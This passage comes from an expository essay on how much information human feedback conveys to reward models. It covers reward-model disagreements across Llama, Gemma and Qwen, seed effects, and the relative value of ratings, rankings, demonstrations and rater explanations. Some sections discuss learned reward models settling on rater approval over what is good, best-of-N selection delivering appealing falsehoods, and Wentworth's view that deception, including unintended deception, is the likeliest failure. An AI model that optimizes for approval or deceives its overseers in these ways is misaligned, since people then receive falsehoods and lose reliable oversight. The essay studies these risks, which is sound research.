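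Smoothing can also remove real differences between people. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that model-made labels, including some from GPT-3, varied less than human labels and failed to preserve minority opinions. Those models were early ones, but newer work also finds that model judges differ from people. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), citations influence models and people alike in some datasets, but in others the models favor superficial features such as the year of a source. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor systems trained on data from a related model, a preference that comes from the judge's origins rather than from what people want. The related model can be the judge itself, a model that either inherits from the judge or is inherited by it, or another member of the same model family.

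Agreement with human labels is the standard check on a model judge, but it cannot detect errors that the judge and the labelers share. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if people's answers on some topic express no real preference, a judge that matches them reproduces noise or bias, and using the judge at scale multiplies it. They recommend testing whether the judge's verdicts change when the question is reworded.

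## What happens on dimensions that the comparisons leave undecided

A reward model scores every output it receives, including outputs that differ in ways no rater judged. If the comparisons don't determine the weight of some attribute, training tends to leave that weight close to its starting point in the pretrained model. Suppose two developers train reward models from different language models on the same dataset, and no pair in the dataset differs in religious language. The two reward models could rank every pair the same way and still differ on whether a condolence message scores higher with a prayer.

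### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues looked for such disagreements among ten leading open reward models. Six were based on Llama, Meta's family of language models, and four on Google's Gemma. The method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and records its score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. When several of the same researchers introduced the method in 2025, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

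Christian and colleagues measured the difference with a dictionary of words that psychologists associate with agency and communion. They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

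These leanings are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, the top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models, and five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based ones.

A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and purity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and purity went in the same direction for both questions, so they may partly reflect a model's tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the question.

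The split between agency and communion was present before anyone trained a reward model. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already showed it in the probabilities they gave to one-word answers, both as assistants and in their original pretrained versions. Christian and colleagues then ran the usual formula for reward-based tuning backwards. For any two language models, some reward would turn the first into the second, and apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt, it equals the difference between their log probabilities. Tokens that neither model would ever produce can dominate this difference, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

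$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p_L(y) + p_G(y)}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_L(y)}{p_G(y)}$$

p_L and p_G are the probabilities that Llama and Gemma give to the answer y. A word with probabilities of 40 and 10 percent scores 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a quadrillion scores almost nothing, although its two probabilities differ by a factor of a million.

Of the 85,517 tokens compared, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size, so larger models from the two families did not converge on this question.

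### How many comparisons it takes to close the gap

The ten public reward models differed in more than their starting points, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and comparisons for both, with the comparisons taken from either Skywork or subsets of Unified Feedback. With Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant.

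The choice of dataset made little difference, but the number of comparisons mattered. The table also includes reward models built on Qwen (a third family of language models) and a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained.

| Starting models | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | about 77,000 | Narrower, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | Roughly closed |
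| Qwen and either of the others | about 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with extra regularization | more than 630,000 | Still large |

The Qwen-based model leaned even further toward communion than the Gemma-based one, and training on Skywork did not narrow its gap at all. The models in the last row were trained with a method meant to preserve the language model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this may also preserve its biases, and say separating the two effects would take more targeted experiments.

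A hundred thousand comparisons is a very large number for adjusting the balance between two kinds of value, given that about 500 per attribute were enough in the earlier calculation with independent attributes. The likely reason is poor coverage, since few pairs in general-purpose datasets require a rater to choose between achievement and relationships. If so, a much smaller set of pairs built around that choice might close the gap. Christian and colleagues leave targeted remedies to future work.

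They also caution that they trained on only a few base models, of two or three billion weights, and tracked only two dimensions of value, so correcting many dimensions at once may take more data. One-word answers to big questions are also very different from ordinary use, although the 2025 work found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens.

A closed gap would show only that the two reward models agree. The experiment did not measure how the raters balance agency against communion, so it can't show whether the models ended up matching the raters' balance. The two models did move toward each other, which is some evidence that the labels contained relevant information. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for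 "decision".

A separate study by Murthy and colleagues (2026) supports the general finding. According to Christian and colleagues, it tracked how language models trade off values during RLHF and found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not disappear.

### The same pretraining with a different seed

Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, their design and their later tuning, and any of these could explain the split. An earlier experiment removed all three differences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to three billion weights. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the model's initial weights and the sample of text it saw. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, all on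 the same preference data.

The 25 largest reward models performed almost equally well on the usual test, averaging 69.2 percent accuracy on held-out pairs of assistant replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been near ties, but reward models from other runs gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than reward models from the same run did, and using larger models did not remove this difference. Agreement among the reward models fell further when Eisenstein and colleagues optimized a summarization system against one reward model, especially if the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak.

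Combining several reward models can partly cancel out accidents of this kind. Five reward models from different pretraining runs gave more reliable scores together than five from the same run, and either combination was better than a single reward model. Combining them didn't remove errors that all five shared. Assistants still overused formulaic answers, and summaries still became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy. A developer can therefore use disagreement between reward models as a warning that the comparisons left something undecided, but agreement doesn't mean that the comparisons decided it correctly.

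### Concepts that almost always agree

Some undecided dimensions separate two concepts that seldom come apart. Suppose that "what raters approve of" and "what is good" favor the same answer on all but a fraction q of pairs. The exceptions might include a confident, well-written medical answer with an error that only a specialist would notice. Among n randomly chosen pairs, about qn separate the two concepts, so a learner needs about 1/q comparisons to see one. The chance of seeing none is

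$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

When q = 0.001, one separating pair appears per 1,000 comparisons on average. The chance of having seen none is still 37 percent after 1,000 comparisons and falls to 5 percent after about 3,000.

If raters make mistakes, it takes more than one separating pair to tell the two concepts apart. Suppose raters pick the answer they would approve of on reflection 73 percent of the time. On a separating pair, the chance of a given choice is then 73 percent under one concept and 27 percent under the other, so each label supplies 0.66 bits of evidence on average. Going from even odds to 19 to 1 takes 4.2 bits, or about 6,400 comparisons at q = 0.001.

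A comparison records what a rater approved of, so when approval and "what is good" favor different responses, the label matches approval. While these separating pairs are scarce, the learner's prior determines which of the two concepts it learns. As they accumulate, the labels outweigh the prior, and the learner settles on approval, which is the wrong concept. The table gives the expected numbers for the filtered HH-RLHF set of 70,781 comparisons.

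| Fraction of pairs that separate the concepts (q) | Comparisons needed to see one | Separating pairs in the dataset | Evidence for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 708 | 467 bits |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 71 | 47 bits |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 7 | 5 bits |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 bits |

The calculation describes an ideal learner that weighs only two hypotheses. Real training puts very little pressure on a reward model to get these pairs right. At q = 0.001, a model that learns the worse-fitting concept loses only 0.00066 bits per comparison and about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. On a test of 1,000 pairs, chance moves measured accuracy by about 1.4 points, so a developer could not tell from the test which concept the model had learned.

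Optimizing for approval can make rare falsehoods common. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a falsehood so appealing that raters would prefer it to any other response. A system that generates 1,000 responses and delivers the one with the highest predicted approval has a 63 percent chance of delivering such a falsehood. Having raters compare more pairs in which the more appealing answer is the worse one helps only if they can recognize the better answer.

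### Relying on the prior

John Wentworth considers a hopeful version of this situation in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He argues that systems trained to predict the world learn "natural abstractions", concepts that summarize the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. For example, almost none of a tree's molecular detail affects anything far away, and many different neural networks end up with a simple internal feature for "tree". Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of such systems would also end up with a simple representation of human values.

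Wentworth considers any feedback that developers collect at best a proxy for human values. If the feedback is noisy enough, though, it may be consistent with the values themselves. A learner that already represents human values could then score well by using that representation, and might never find that modeling the feedback process would score slightly better. This requires data good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the data differ from them. Wentworth says of this range of data quality that "this window may not even exist."

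The arithmetic above shows roughly how wide this window is. If the learner initially favors "what is good" by 1,000 to 1, bringing the odds to even takes 10 bits of evidence, or about 15 separating pairs. At q = 0.001, those pairs arrive within about 15,000 comparisons, far fewer than most datasets contain. At q = 0.00001, it could take more than a million comparisons. More careful labeling widens the window by making q smaller, while adding more labels of the same kind uses it up.

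Wentworth put the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20 percent if the representation exists, and at about 10 percent overall in the short term. The failure he most expected was deception, including unintended deception, which arises when developers keep whichever systems appear to work. A reader's comment on the essay adds that a good predictor will also represent what various groups of people say about values. There are many such concepts, and they would fit most feedback better than the values themselves.

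### Whether knowing about values is enough

Language models have since made the first half of Wentworth's picture look more plausible. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and would do so openly when asked. He concludes that developers could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". Barnett says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, expected it to be hard both to specify a function that matches human judgment and to get an AI system to care about it. He argues that the first problem has turned out to be easier than they suggested. He does not claim that they expected AI systems to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

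Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a very capable system to predict human judgments accurately. He said the complexity of value matters because developers have to get something complicated into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. Barnett quotes a passage from MIRI's 2017 research agenda that illustrates this difference. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them object to contraceptives.

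Barnett's point about description length is that "ask the language model what is good" is a very short instruction, and he accepted a summary along those lines in the discussion. One critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another participant pointed out that the comparison is not quite fair, because a stranger on the phone would be slow and would lack the context that a language model built into the system already has.

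A more technical reply is that as a model's knowledge improves, it takes fewer bits to specify anything the model represents, including the wrong concepts. Suppose "what is good" takes 12 bits to specify and "what raters approve of" takes 8. The prior then favors approval by 16 to 1. If a better model shortens these to 7 and 3 bits, the odds stay the same. A small K(V | M) therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed to distinguish human values from unrelated concepts, but it gives no advantage over a neighboring concept whose description shortened by the same number of bits.

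The two sides also use "human values" in different senses. If it means the answers people give when asked, a language model is already a fairly good source. Yudkowsky and his colleagues usually mean something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Under that definition, approval and value differ on a larger fraction of pairs, and no present-day rater can label those pairs reliably.

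### What the two sides can point to

Barnett's best evidence is everyday behavior. A year later, he restated his claim as one about behavior, saying that language models usually do what a user meant, whereas the systems imagined in older thought experiments followed flawed instructions literally. This is good evidence that a modest amount of training can get a model to do what users mean in ordinary requests. It is much weaker evidence about rare cases, where approval and value differ, or about systems under much stronger optimization.

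The experiments with reward models complicate the idea of simply asking a model. Llama and Gemma both learned from huge amounts of human writing, yet they lean different ways between love and freedom on a question about what matters most. A developer who used either model as a value function would inherit its leaning. People disagree about this too, so neither model is plainly mistaken, but the choice of base model would decide a question that raters were supposed to decide.

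Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting human preferences and sharing them is sound in principle, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues loosely fit it. Their systems learned to produce responses that one reward model scored highly, including some that other reward models trained on the same judgments scored lower. But the systems were small, and nobody established that they knew which responses people would prefer. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay fairly objected to stronger claims, arguing that if training reliably changes what a model does, critics need to say what observation would show that the model predicts human preferences without sharing them.

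Wentworth returned to the question in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), where he guessed that he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over natural abstractions. He wrote that a 99 percent chance of doom seems reasonable to him if AI systems have concepts that don't translate into human ones, and he gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right about this. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI system. He expects AI and human concepts to match less well when they depend on the thinker's own makeup, as "easy to understand" does, and he counts human values among these.

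Yudkowsky, however, suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can robustly point a system in any direction its developers choose, even when the system already contains the right concept. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about this, because he does not expect that kind of training to do so either. He instead hopes for methods such as finding the relevant concept inside a trained model and directing the system at it, which would not depend on comparisons to select the concept.

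## What ratings, rankings and demonstrations add

Besides picking one of two outputs, raters can score an answer, rank several answers, correct a mistake, or write the answer they would have wanted. Each of these can supply more than one bit of information, and the same calculation gives the limit for all of them.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists them. To describe a form of feedback, a developer specifies the options and a grounding function, which translates each option into behavior that a reward function can score. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs, which need no translation. When someone can switch off a robot, the options are to switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off translates to the robot's path so far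 followed by standing still, and doing nothing translates to the robot completing its planned path. An instruction such as "Avoid the rug" translates to all the paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely.

If r is the reward function, the person picks option c with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in S} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is high, they almost always choose the best option. With two outputs and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

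A choice cannot supply more information than its own entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. The ceiling for any form of feedback is therefore the logarithm of the number of options:

$$I(V; C) \le \log_2 |S|$$

| Feedback | Options | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with ties allowed | 3 | 1.6 |
| Preference on an eight-point scale | 8 | 3 |
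| Best of 16 answers | 16 | 4 |
| Stopping a robot at any point in 100 steps | 101 | 6.7 |
| Five attributes rated on five-point scales | 3,125 | 11.6 |
| Ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 |
| Written answer of 300 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | about 5,000 |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons but provides at most 18.5 bits of information, because some of the comparisons follow from others. For example, if a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must be above C.

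The figure for a written answer is far too high, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Ord estimates that ordinary text contains 3 bits per token, so 300 tokens contain about 900 bits, and most of those concern facts and wording rather than the writer's values.

### Why ratings and rankings fall short

Suppose a rater ranks nine answers by repeatedly picking the best of those that remain. Picking the best is easier from a shorter list, so assume the rater is right 50 percent of the time with nine answers left, rising by five percentage points with each pick to 85 percent with two left. If wrong picks are spread evenly over the other answers, the whole ranking provides 5.7 bits of information, less than a third of the maximum. One mistake can also affect many pairs. A rater who puts the best answer last and orders the rest correctly gets eight of the 36 pairs wrong, and a developer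 who trains on the pairs as independent labels counts that mistake eight times.

Ratings lose information in similar ways. A five-point rating carries at most 2.3 bits. If it matches the score the rater would give on reflection 60 percent of the time, it carries about 0.55 bits when the errors are spread evenly over the other scores, and 1.1 bits when they are always one step off. Ratings of different attributes also overlap, because a rater who likes an answer may mark it up on everything. If four more ratings each have an 80 percent chance of matching the first, the maximum for all five falls from 11.6 to 6.8 bits, even if the rater makes no mistakes.

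People also use rating scales inconsistently: the same person may score an answer differently on different occasions, and two people with the same opinion of an answer may give it different scores. Comparisons avoid the problem of differences between raters, since a lenient rater is lenient toward both answers. This helps explain why developers may prefer comparisons even though ratings can in principle reveal more.

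### Strength of preference

A rater can also say how much better one answer is than the other. This could help a learner identify the more reliable labels and learn how large the difference is.

The first benefit looks small in the ten-person study of repeated judgments, where the repeat rates imply about 0.38 bits per label for strong preferences and 0.13 for slight ones. A learner gets an average of 0.28 bits per label with the strength ratings and 0.26 without them. Most of the ratings' value must therefore come from what they reveal about the size of the difference.

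When an AI system has to choose between a safe, mediocre result and a gamble on an excellent one, the right choice depends on how much better some results are than others, as well as on their order. With ordinary labels, a learner infers the size of these differences from how often raters pick the worse answer, so if raters never erred, the labels would contain no evidence of it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, for raters who compare short clips of behavior. If people prefer the clip with the greater total reward, as is usually assumed, even unlimited comparisons without noise may fail to identify a reward function that leads to the right behavior.

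Strength ratings could supply what is missing, but only if the learner makes the right assumption about what they measure. In an example from Knox and colleagues, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second, where the driver made better decisions. If a rater called the second clip "much better", that would mislead a learner that assumes ratings reflect total reward more than a plain comparison would. Knox and colleagues instead model preferences by regret, meaning how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. In a grid-world driving task, this model predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and it produced behavior closer to what people wanted.

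### The case for continuous scores

Mohsin and colleagues make a much stronger claim for replacing labels with scores. They compare learning the order of K answers to each of N problems from binary labels and from a numerical utility for each answer. By their count, labels require on the order of NK² log K comparisons and utilities only NK observations, which is fewer by a factor of K log K. For the eight answers per problem in their experiments, they estimate that factor at about 24.

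That figure overstates the advantage. Eight answers form only 28 pairs, and error-free labels on all 28 determine the full order. A sorting procedure that chooses each pair based on earlier labels needs at most 16. Eight scores therefore replace 16 to 28 labels, or 2 to 3.5 labels per score. A requirement of K² log K labels could come from drawing pairs at random, with repeats, but developers don't have to collect labels that way.

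The count also treats a score and a label as one observation each, although a score to two decimal places can hold over 6 bits. It assumes that the learner sees the true utility, but for noisy numerical scores, Shah and colleagues found the same d/n rate as for comparisons.

Scores gave a modest gain over binary labels when Mohsin and colleagues trained three language models on each, using increasing shares of their data. Labels did slightly better with a quarter of the data, by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, but scores did better by 2.2 to 2.5 points with all of it. Training on scores with three quarters of the data came within 0.3 points of training on labels with all of it, for all three models, so scores reduced the data needed by about a quarter. A language model produced all the scores by judging the correctness, efficiency and coherence of solutions to math problems, so the experiment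 gives no evidence about how well people could supply such numbers for questions of value.

### Picking the best of many

A rater who picks the best of 16 answers can supply up to 4 bits of information, but best-of-N datasets usually keep only the winner and one other answer. In an ordinary comparison, developers choose both answers, so only the rater's choice between them gives information about the rater's values, and that is at most one bit. A best-of-N pair can still carry more than one bit because the rater's values also helped determine which of the 16 answers appears in the pair as the winner.

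Pukdee and colleagues tested this using responses from a Llama model, with a reward model as the judge. A new reward model trained on about 2,000 pairs, with each winner chosen from 16 responses, was as accurate as one trained on about 8,000 ordinary pairs. The two datasets happen to have the same maximum number of bits, since there are four times as many ordinary pairs but each can supply only a quarter as many bits.

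The smaller dataset may still take people more work to produce. Finding the best of 16 responses through a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best of N responses takes at most log₂ N comparisons, or four for 16 responses, but that is the number of rounds in the tournament. A rater using this method would make about 31,000 comparisons for the smaller dataset and 8,000 for the larger one. Picking from many responses saves effort only if the rater can find the best one much faster, as Pukdee and colleagues suggest may be possible with images.

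A large N can also reduce accuracy when pairs are plentiful. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, ordinary pairs gave up to 10 percentage points higher accuracy than best-of-8 pairs, because selecting the best responses leaves few comparisons among middling ones. This did not happen with the Llama responses.

### Demonstrations

In a demonstration, a person carries out the task instead of judging attempts at it. The person chooses from everything they could have done, so a single demonstration can convey a great deal of information. Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons in simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on the weights of three colors. Demonstrations narrowed down the weights quickly and then stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually more precise, and using both combined these advantages.

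Demonstrations stop helping because they show only which path is best. Many different weights can make the same path best, and seeing that path again doesn't help tell them apart, though a comparison between two inferior paths can.

The simulated demonstrators never made mistakes. When Ghosal and colleagues varied the rationality parameter β in similar grid worlds, demonstrations were more informative when people were highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when people were erratic, even though β was the same for both forms of feedback. Developers therefore can't rely on the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

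Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which a person cares about one of several possible directions, each with two extreme options and many mild ones. An erratic demonstrator often picks a mild or irrelevant option, which reveals little. A comparison can offer only the two extremes of a direction, but that direction may not matter to the person, who then picks at random. With ten directions, a flawless demonstration supplies 4.3 bits, while a flawless choice between the extremes of one direction supplies only 0.1 bits on average. Which form is better depends on how often people err, how many uninformative options they have, and how well the learner can guess what to ask.

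In practice, β also differs between forms of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people give comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world, where the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The participants answered comparisons almost perfectly, and measuring each form's reliability improved learning from the demonstrations. Comparisons may also be more reliable than demonstrations for language models when raters can recognize a good answer but can't write one.

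### Edits and corrections

The information in a person's change to a robot's path depends on which alternatives the learner assumes the person had. Jeon and colleagues describe two interpretations. If the learner treats the change as an improvement, the only options are the old path and the new one, so the choice supplies at most one bit. If the learner treats it as a correction, the person chose one push from all the pushes they could have given, and the robot smoothly adjusts the rest of its path to fit.

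The same applies to text. Suppose a rater changes "He knew you loved him" to "You can't know what he thought" in the reply to the grieving woman. A learner that stores the two versions as a preference pair and uses only their order gets at most one bit. If it instead models the change as a choice from 1,000 equally likely edits, it can get up to about 10 bits.

The larger set of options increases the risk of error. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can infer the wrong reward because it is wrong about options it never sees. For example, a rater who fixes a typo and leaves a false statement may have approved of the statement or missed it. A learner that assumes the rater considered every possible edit takes the unedited statement as approved.

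### Bits per minute

For a developer with a fixed budget, the best form of feedback is whichever gives the most information per minute of rater time. Jeon and colleagues note that developers can account for this time when they choose what to ask, but their experiments count only the number of questions. Ghosal and colleagues leave raters' time and mental effort to future work.

Figures for how quickly comparisons yield information vary enormously. Participants in Xing's experiment with rotated bars supplied 0.33 bits in about two seconds, or roughly 10 bits a minute. Liu and colleagues' annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week. If twenty of them each worked 40 hours, a judgment took 16 to 24 minutes, and at 0.36 bits per label each annotator supplied about one bit an hour. The true rate was probably higher, because there were fewer than twenty annotators and they may have worked shorter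 weeks. Still, reading and checking long answers takes far more time than choosing between them.

Without timings for the other forms of feedback, it is only possible to calculate when they would match comparisons in information per minute. A comparison that is right 85 percent of the time supplies 0.39 bits. The ranking in the earlier example supplies 5.7, so it is the better use of time if it takes less than about 15 times as long. The rater has only four and a half times as much text to read, nine answers instead of two, which leaves considerable time for sorting them. A rater who spends half an hour writing an answer instead of making ten comparisons needs to convey only 3.9 bits about values to match them. The text contains roughly 900 bits, but how many of those concern values is unknown.

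Some feedback takes people no extra time. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and infers that people avoid walking on it. People also reveal something by choosing one form of feedback over another, such as switching a robot off instead of correcting it.

### Greater precision or a new dimension

Getting more information from a rater does not necessarily cover more dimensions of their values. Asking how strongly they prefer one of two answers can give a more precise estimate along the direction in which the answers differ, but no information about any other direction. A ranking of nine answers covers at most eight independent directions, and fewer if the answers all resemble one another.

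Rating sheets cover only the attributes their designers thought of. They also record how an answer scores on each attribute, but not how much the rater cares about that attribute. To learn that, a developer also needs the rater's overall judgment of the answer.

Demonstrations and edits can introduce something that no earlier output contained. If every reply from the model either reassures the grieving woman or gives her advice, comparing those replies cannot show that a rater wants her to talk about her father. A rater who writes the reply can ask her what he was like. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same advantage with a robot that must cross a room. A demonstration that reaches the goal gives evidence about the value of reaching it, because the person could have stopped somewhere else, while a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal gives none.

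The learner must still be able to represent the new attribute, or it will fit the demonstration using the attributes it already has. A single demonstration also tends to change several things at once. The rater's reply may ask about the father, but it may also be shorter and omit the usual condolences. Having the rater compare versions that differ in only one of these ways could then establish which of them the rater cares about.

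## What raters' explanations add

A rater can also say why one output is better. If a rater picks the candid reply to the grieving woman, the choice alone doesn't show whether the reason was the reply's honesty, its brevity or its question about her father. A learner may need many more comparisons to separate these attributes, while the rater may be able to name the right one in a few words.

### Naming the attribute that decided the choice

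Suppose two outputs differ in 16 attributes, one of them decided the choice, and the learner considers all 16 equally likely. Naming the deciding attribute then supplies log₂ 16, or 4 bits, on top of the choice. If R is the stated reason, and V and C are again the rater's values and choice, then

$$I(V; C, R) = I(V; C) + I(V; R \mid C) \le 1 + \log_2 16 = 5 \ \text{bits}$$

The extra bits come from what the reason implies about the weights. The choice alone shows only whether the 16 attributes' contributions to the difference in reward add up to a positive or a negative number. If the deciding attribute is the one that contributes most, naming it also shows that its contribution exceeds each of the other 15.

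A learner that already gives one attribute a 50 percent chance, and splits the rest evenly among the other 15, gains only 3 bits from a correct reason. Raters' mistakes reduce the gain more. If raters name the right attribute 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the others at random, a reason supplies about 1.5 bits. That is still four times the 0.36 bits from a label, so asking for a reason is worthwhile if giving one takes less time than four more comparisons. It probably does when the outputs are long, because the rater has already read them.

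Raters' reasons help most when few attributes matter. In the earlier example with 10 relevant attributes among 4,096, identifying the ten takes about 600 labels if each label provides 0.16 bits. If each of the ten decides a tenth of the choices and raters always name the deciding attribute, it takes an average of 29 reasons to mention all ten.

A rater can also name an attribute that the learner never considered. No method of selecting pairs by expected information gain can supply one. If a developer scores replies to the grieving woman on the same six attributes as before, a rater who rejects the reassuring reply because "it puts words in a dead man's mouth" has given the developer a seventh.

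### What the learner has to understand

The length of an explanation is a poor guide to how much it reveals about values. A 60-word explanation contains roughly 240 bits by Ord's estimate, but most of these concern facts and wording, as in a written answer. In the example with 16 attributes, at most 4 of those bits identify which attribute decided the choice. A longer explanation can reveal more if it adds a condition, such as that candor is welcome only after some comfort, but not if it only repeats the same point.

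The 4 bits are also useful only to a learner that can recognize the attribute. For a language model that has the concept of condescension, "it is condescending" can replace a description thousands of bits long, but for a learner without the concept, the phrase is an arbitrary tag.

Teaching between people shows a similar dependence. In *Show or Tell?* (2023), Sumers and colleagues had participants teach one another concepts either in words or by example. Words worked better for complex concepts. But when the experimenters hid features such as shape and color from the teachers, teaching in words became much less effective, while teaching by example did not.

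*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses raters' reasons to create additional training pairs. A rater compares two mushrooms described by six features, such as color, shape and smell, and says which features mattered. The learner infers that the others did not matter for this pair, so swapping them between the mushrooms should not change the preference. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and the rater mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination gives 31 new pairs with the same label.

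These pairs contain only the information in the original choice and reason, but in a form that ordinary reward training can use. The inference that an unmentioned feature doesn't matter can be wrong, for example if a rater thought the feature too obvious to mention. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the values found in the pair, so that the learner is not trained to ignore an unmentioned feature in every case.

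In simulations with error-free answers, combining these extra pairs with questions about which mushroom was better on each feature produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than using choices alone, especially when only one of the six features affected the reward. The combination also did better when GPT-4 listed the relevant features from real people's written descriptions of preferences among flights.

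Peng and colleagues then repeated the mushroom task with 36 people and found the same advantage. However, they gave participants the reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so everyone knew why one mushroom was better. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they know, but not that they know the reasons for their own preferences. It also gives little idea of how much extra time explanations take. Participants who compared each feature took significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, but those who also wrote descriptions did not. With 12 people in each group, these differences are probably mostly noise.

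### Explanations as text to imitate

The simplest way to train on explanations is to have a model reproduce them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using a dataset that adds comparisons and written justifications to the ratings in HelpSteer2. They asked for three to five annotators per pair. Each annotator rated both responses on five attributes, said which was better and by how much, and explained the choice in writing. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

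Researchers trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to pick the better of two responses. One version wrote a justification before its verdict, and another gave only the verdict. The table shows each version's accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Test category | Justification and verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, good against bad responses | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Chat, great against good responses | 82.2 | 80.0 |
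| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Math and code | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Average | 88.1 | 90.0 |

Justifications helped only in the second category, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to their training data. They hurt most in math and code, where the annotators' reasons about general conversations may not apply. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same pairs scored 91.5 percent, higher than both versions. Giving more weight to pairs with strong preferences raised that to 92.7 percent, so a numerical rating of preference strength improved accuracy, although written explanations lowered it overall.

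Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one response is better more effectively by inferring the reasons itself than by training on people's explanations. Another likely cause is that imitation weights every word of an explanation equally, although few of the words identify the attribute that decided the rater's choice. Morris and colleagues proposed a similar reason why imitating worked math solutions did so much worse than rewarding right answers. Wang and colleagues caution that a larger dataset or more structured explanations could change the result.

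Imitating human explanations also gave weak results in a later experiment that used more of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained two smaller models to imitate about 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3-Preference. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 61.4 percent for Qwen3-4B and rose from 63.1 to 65.2 percent for Gemma3-12B. Rewarding the models for correct verdicts gave higher accuracy, 65.9 and 67.4 percent, but this training used five times as many pairs.

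### Explanations as a standard for judging

Researchers have recently used people's explanations to grade the critiques that generative reward models write during training. These models critique two responses before choosing one. If developers reward only the choice, a model can get the reward half the time by guessing, regardless of what it writes in its critique.

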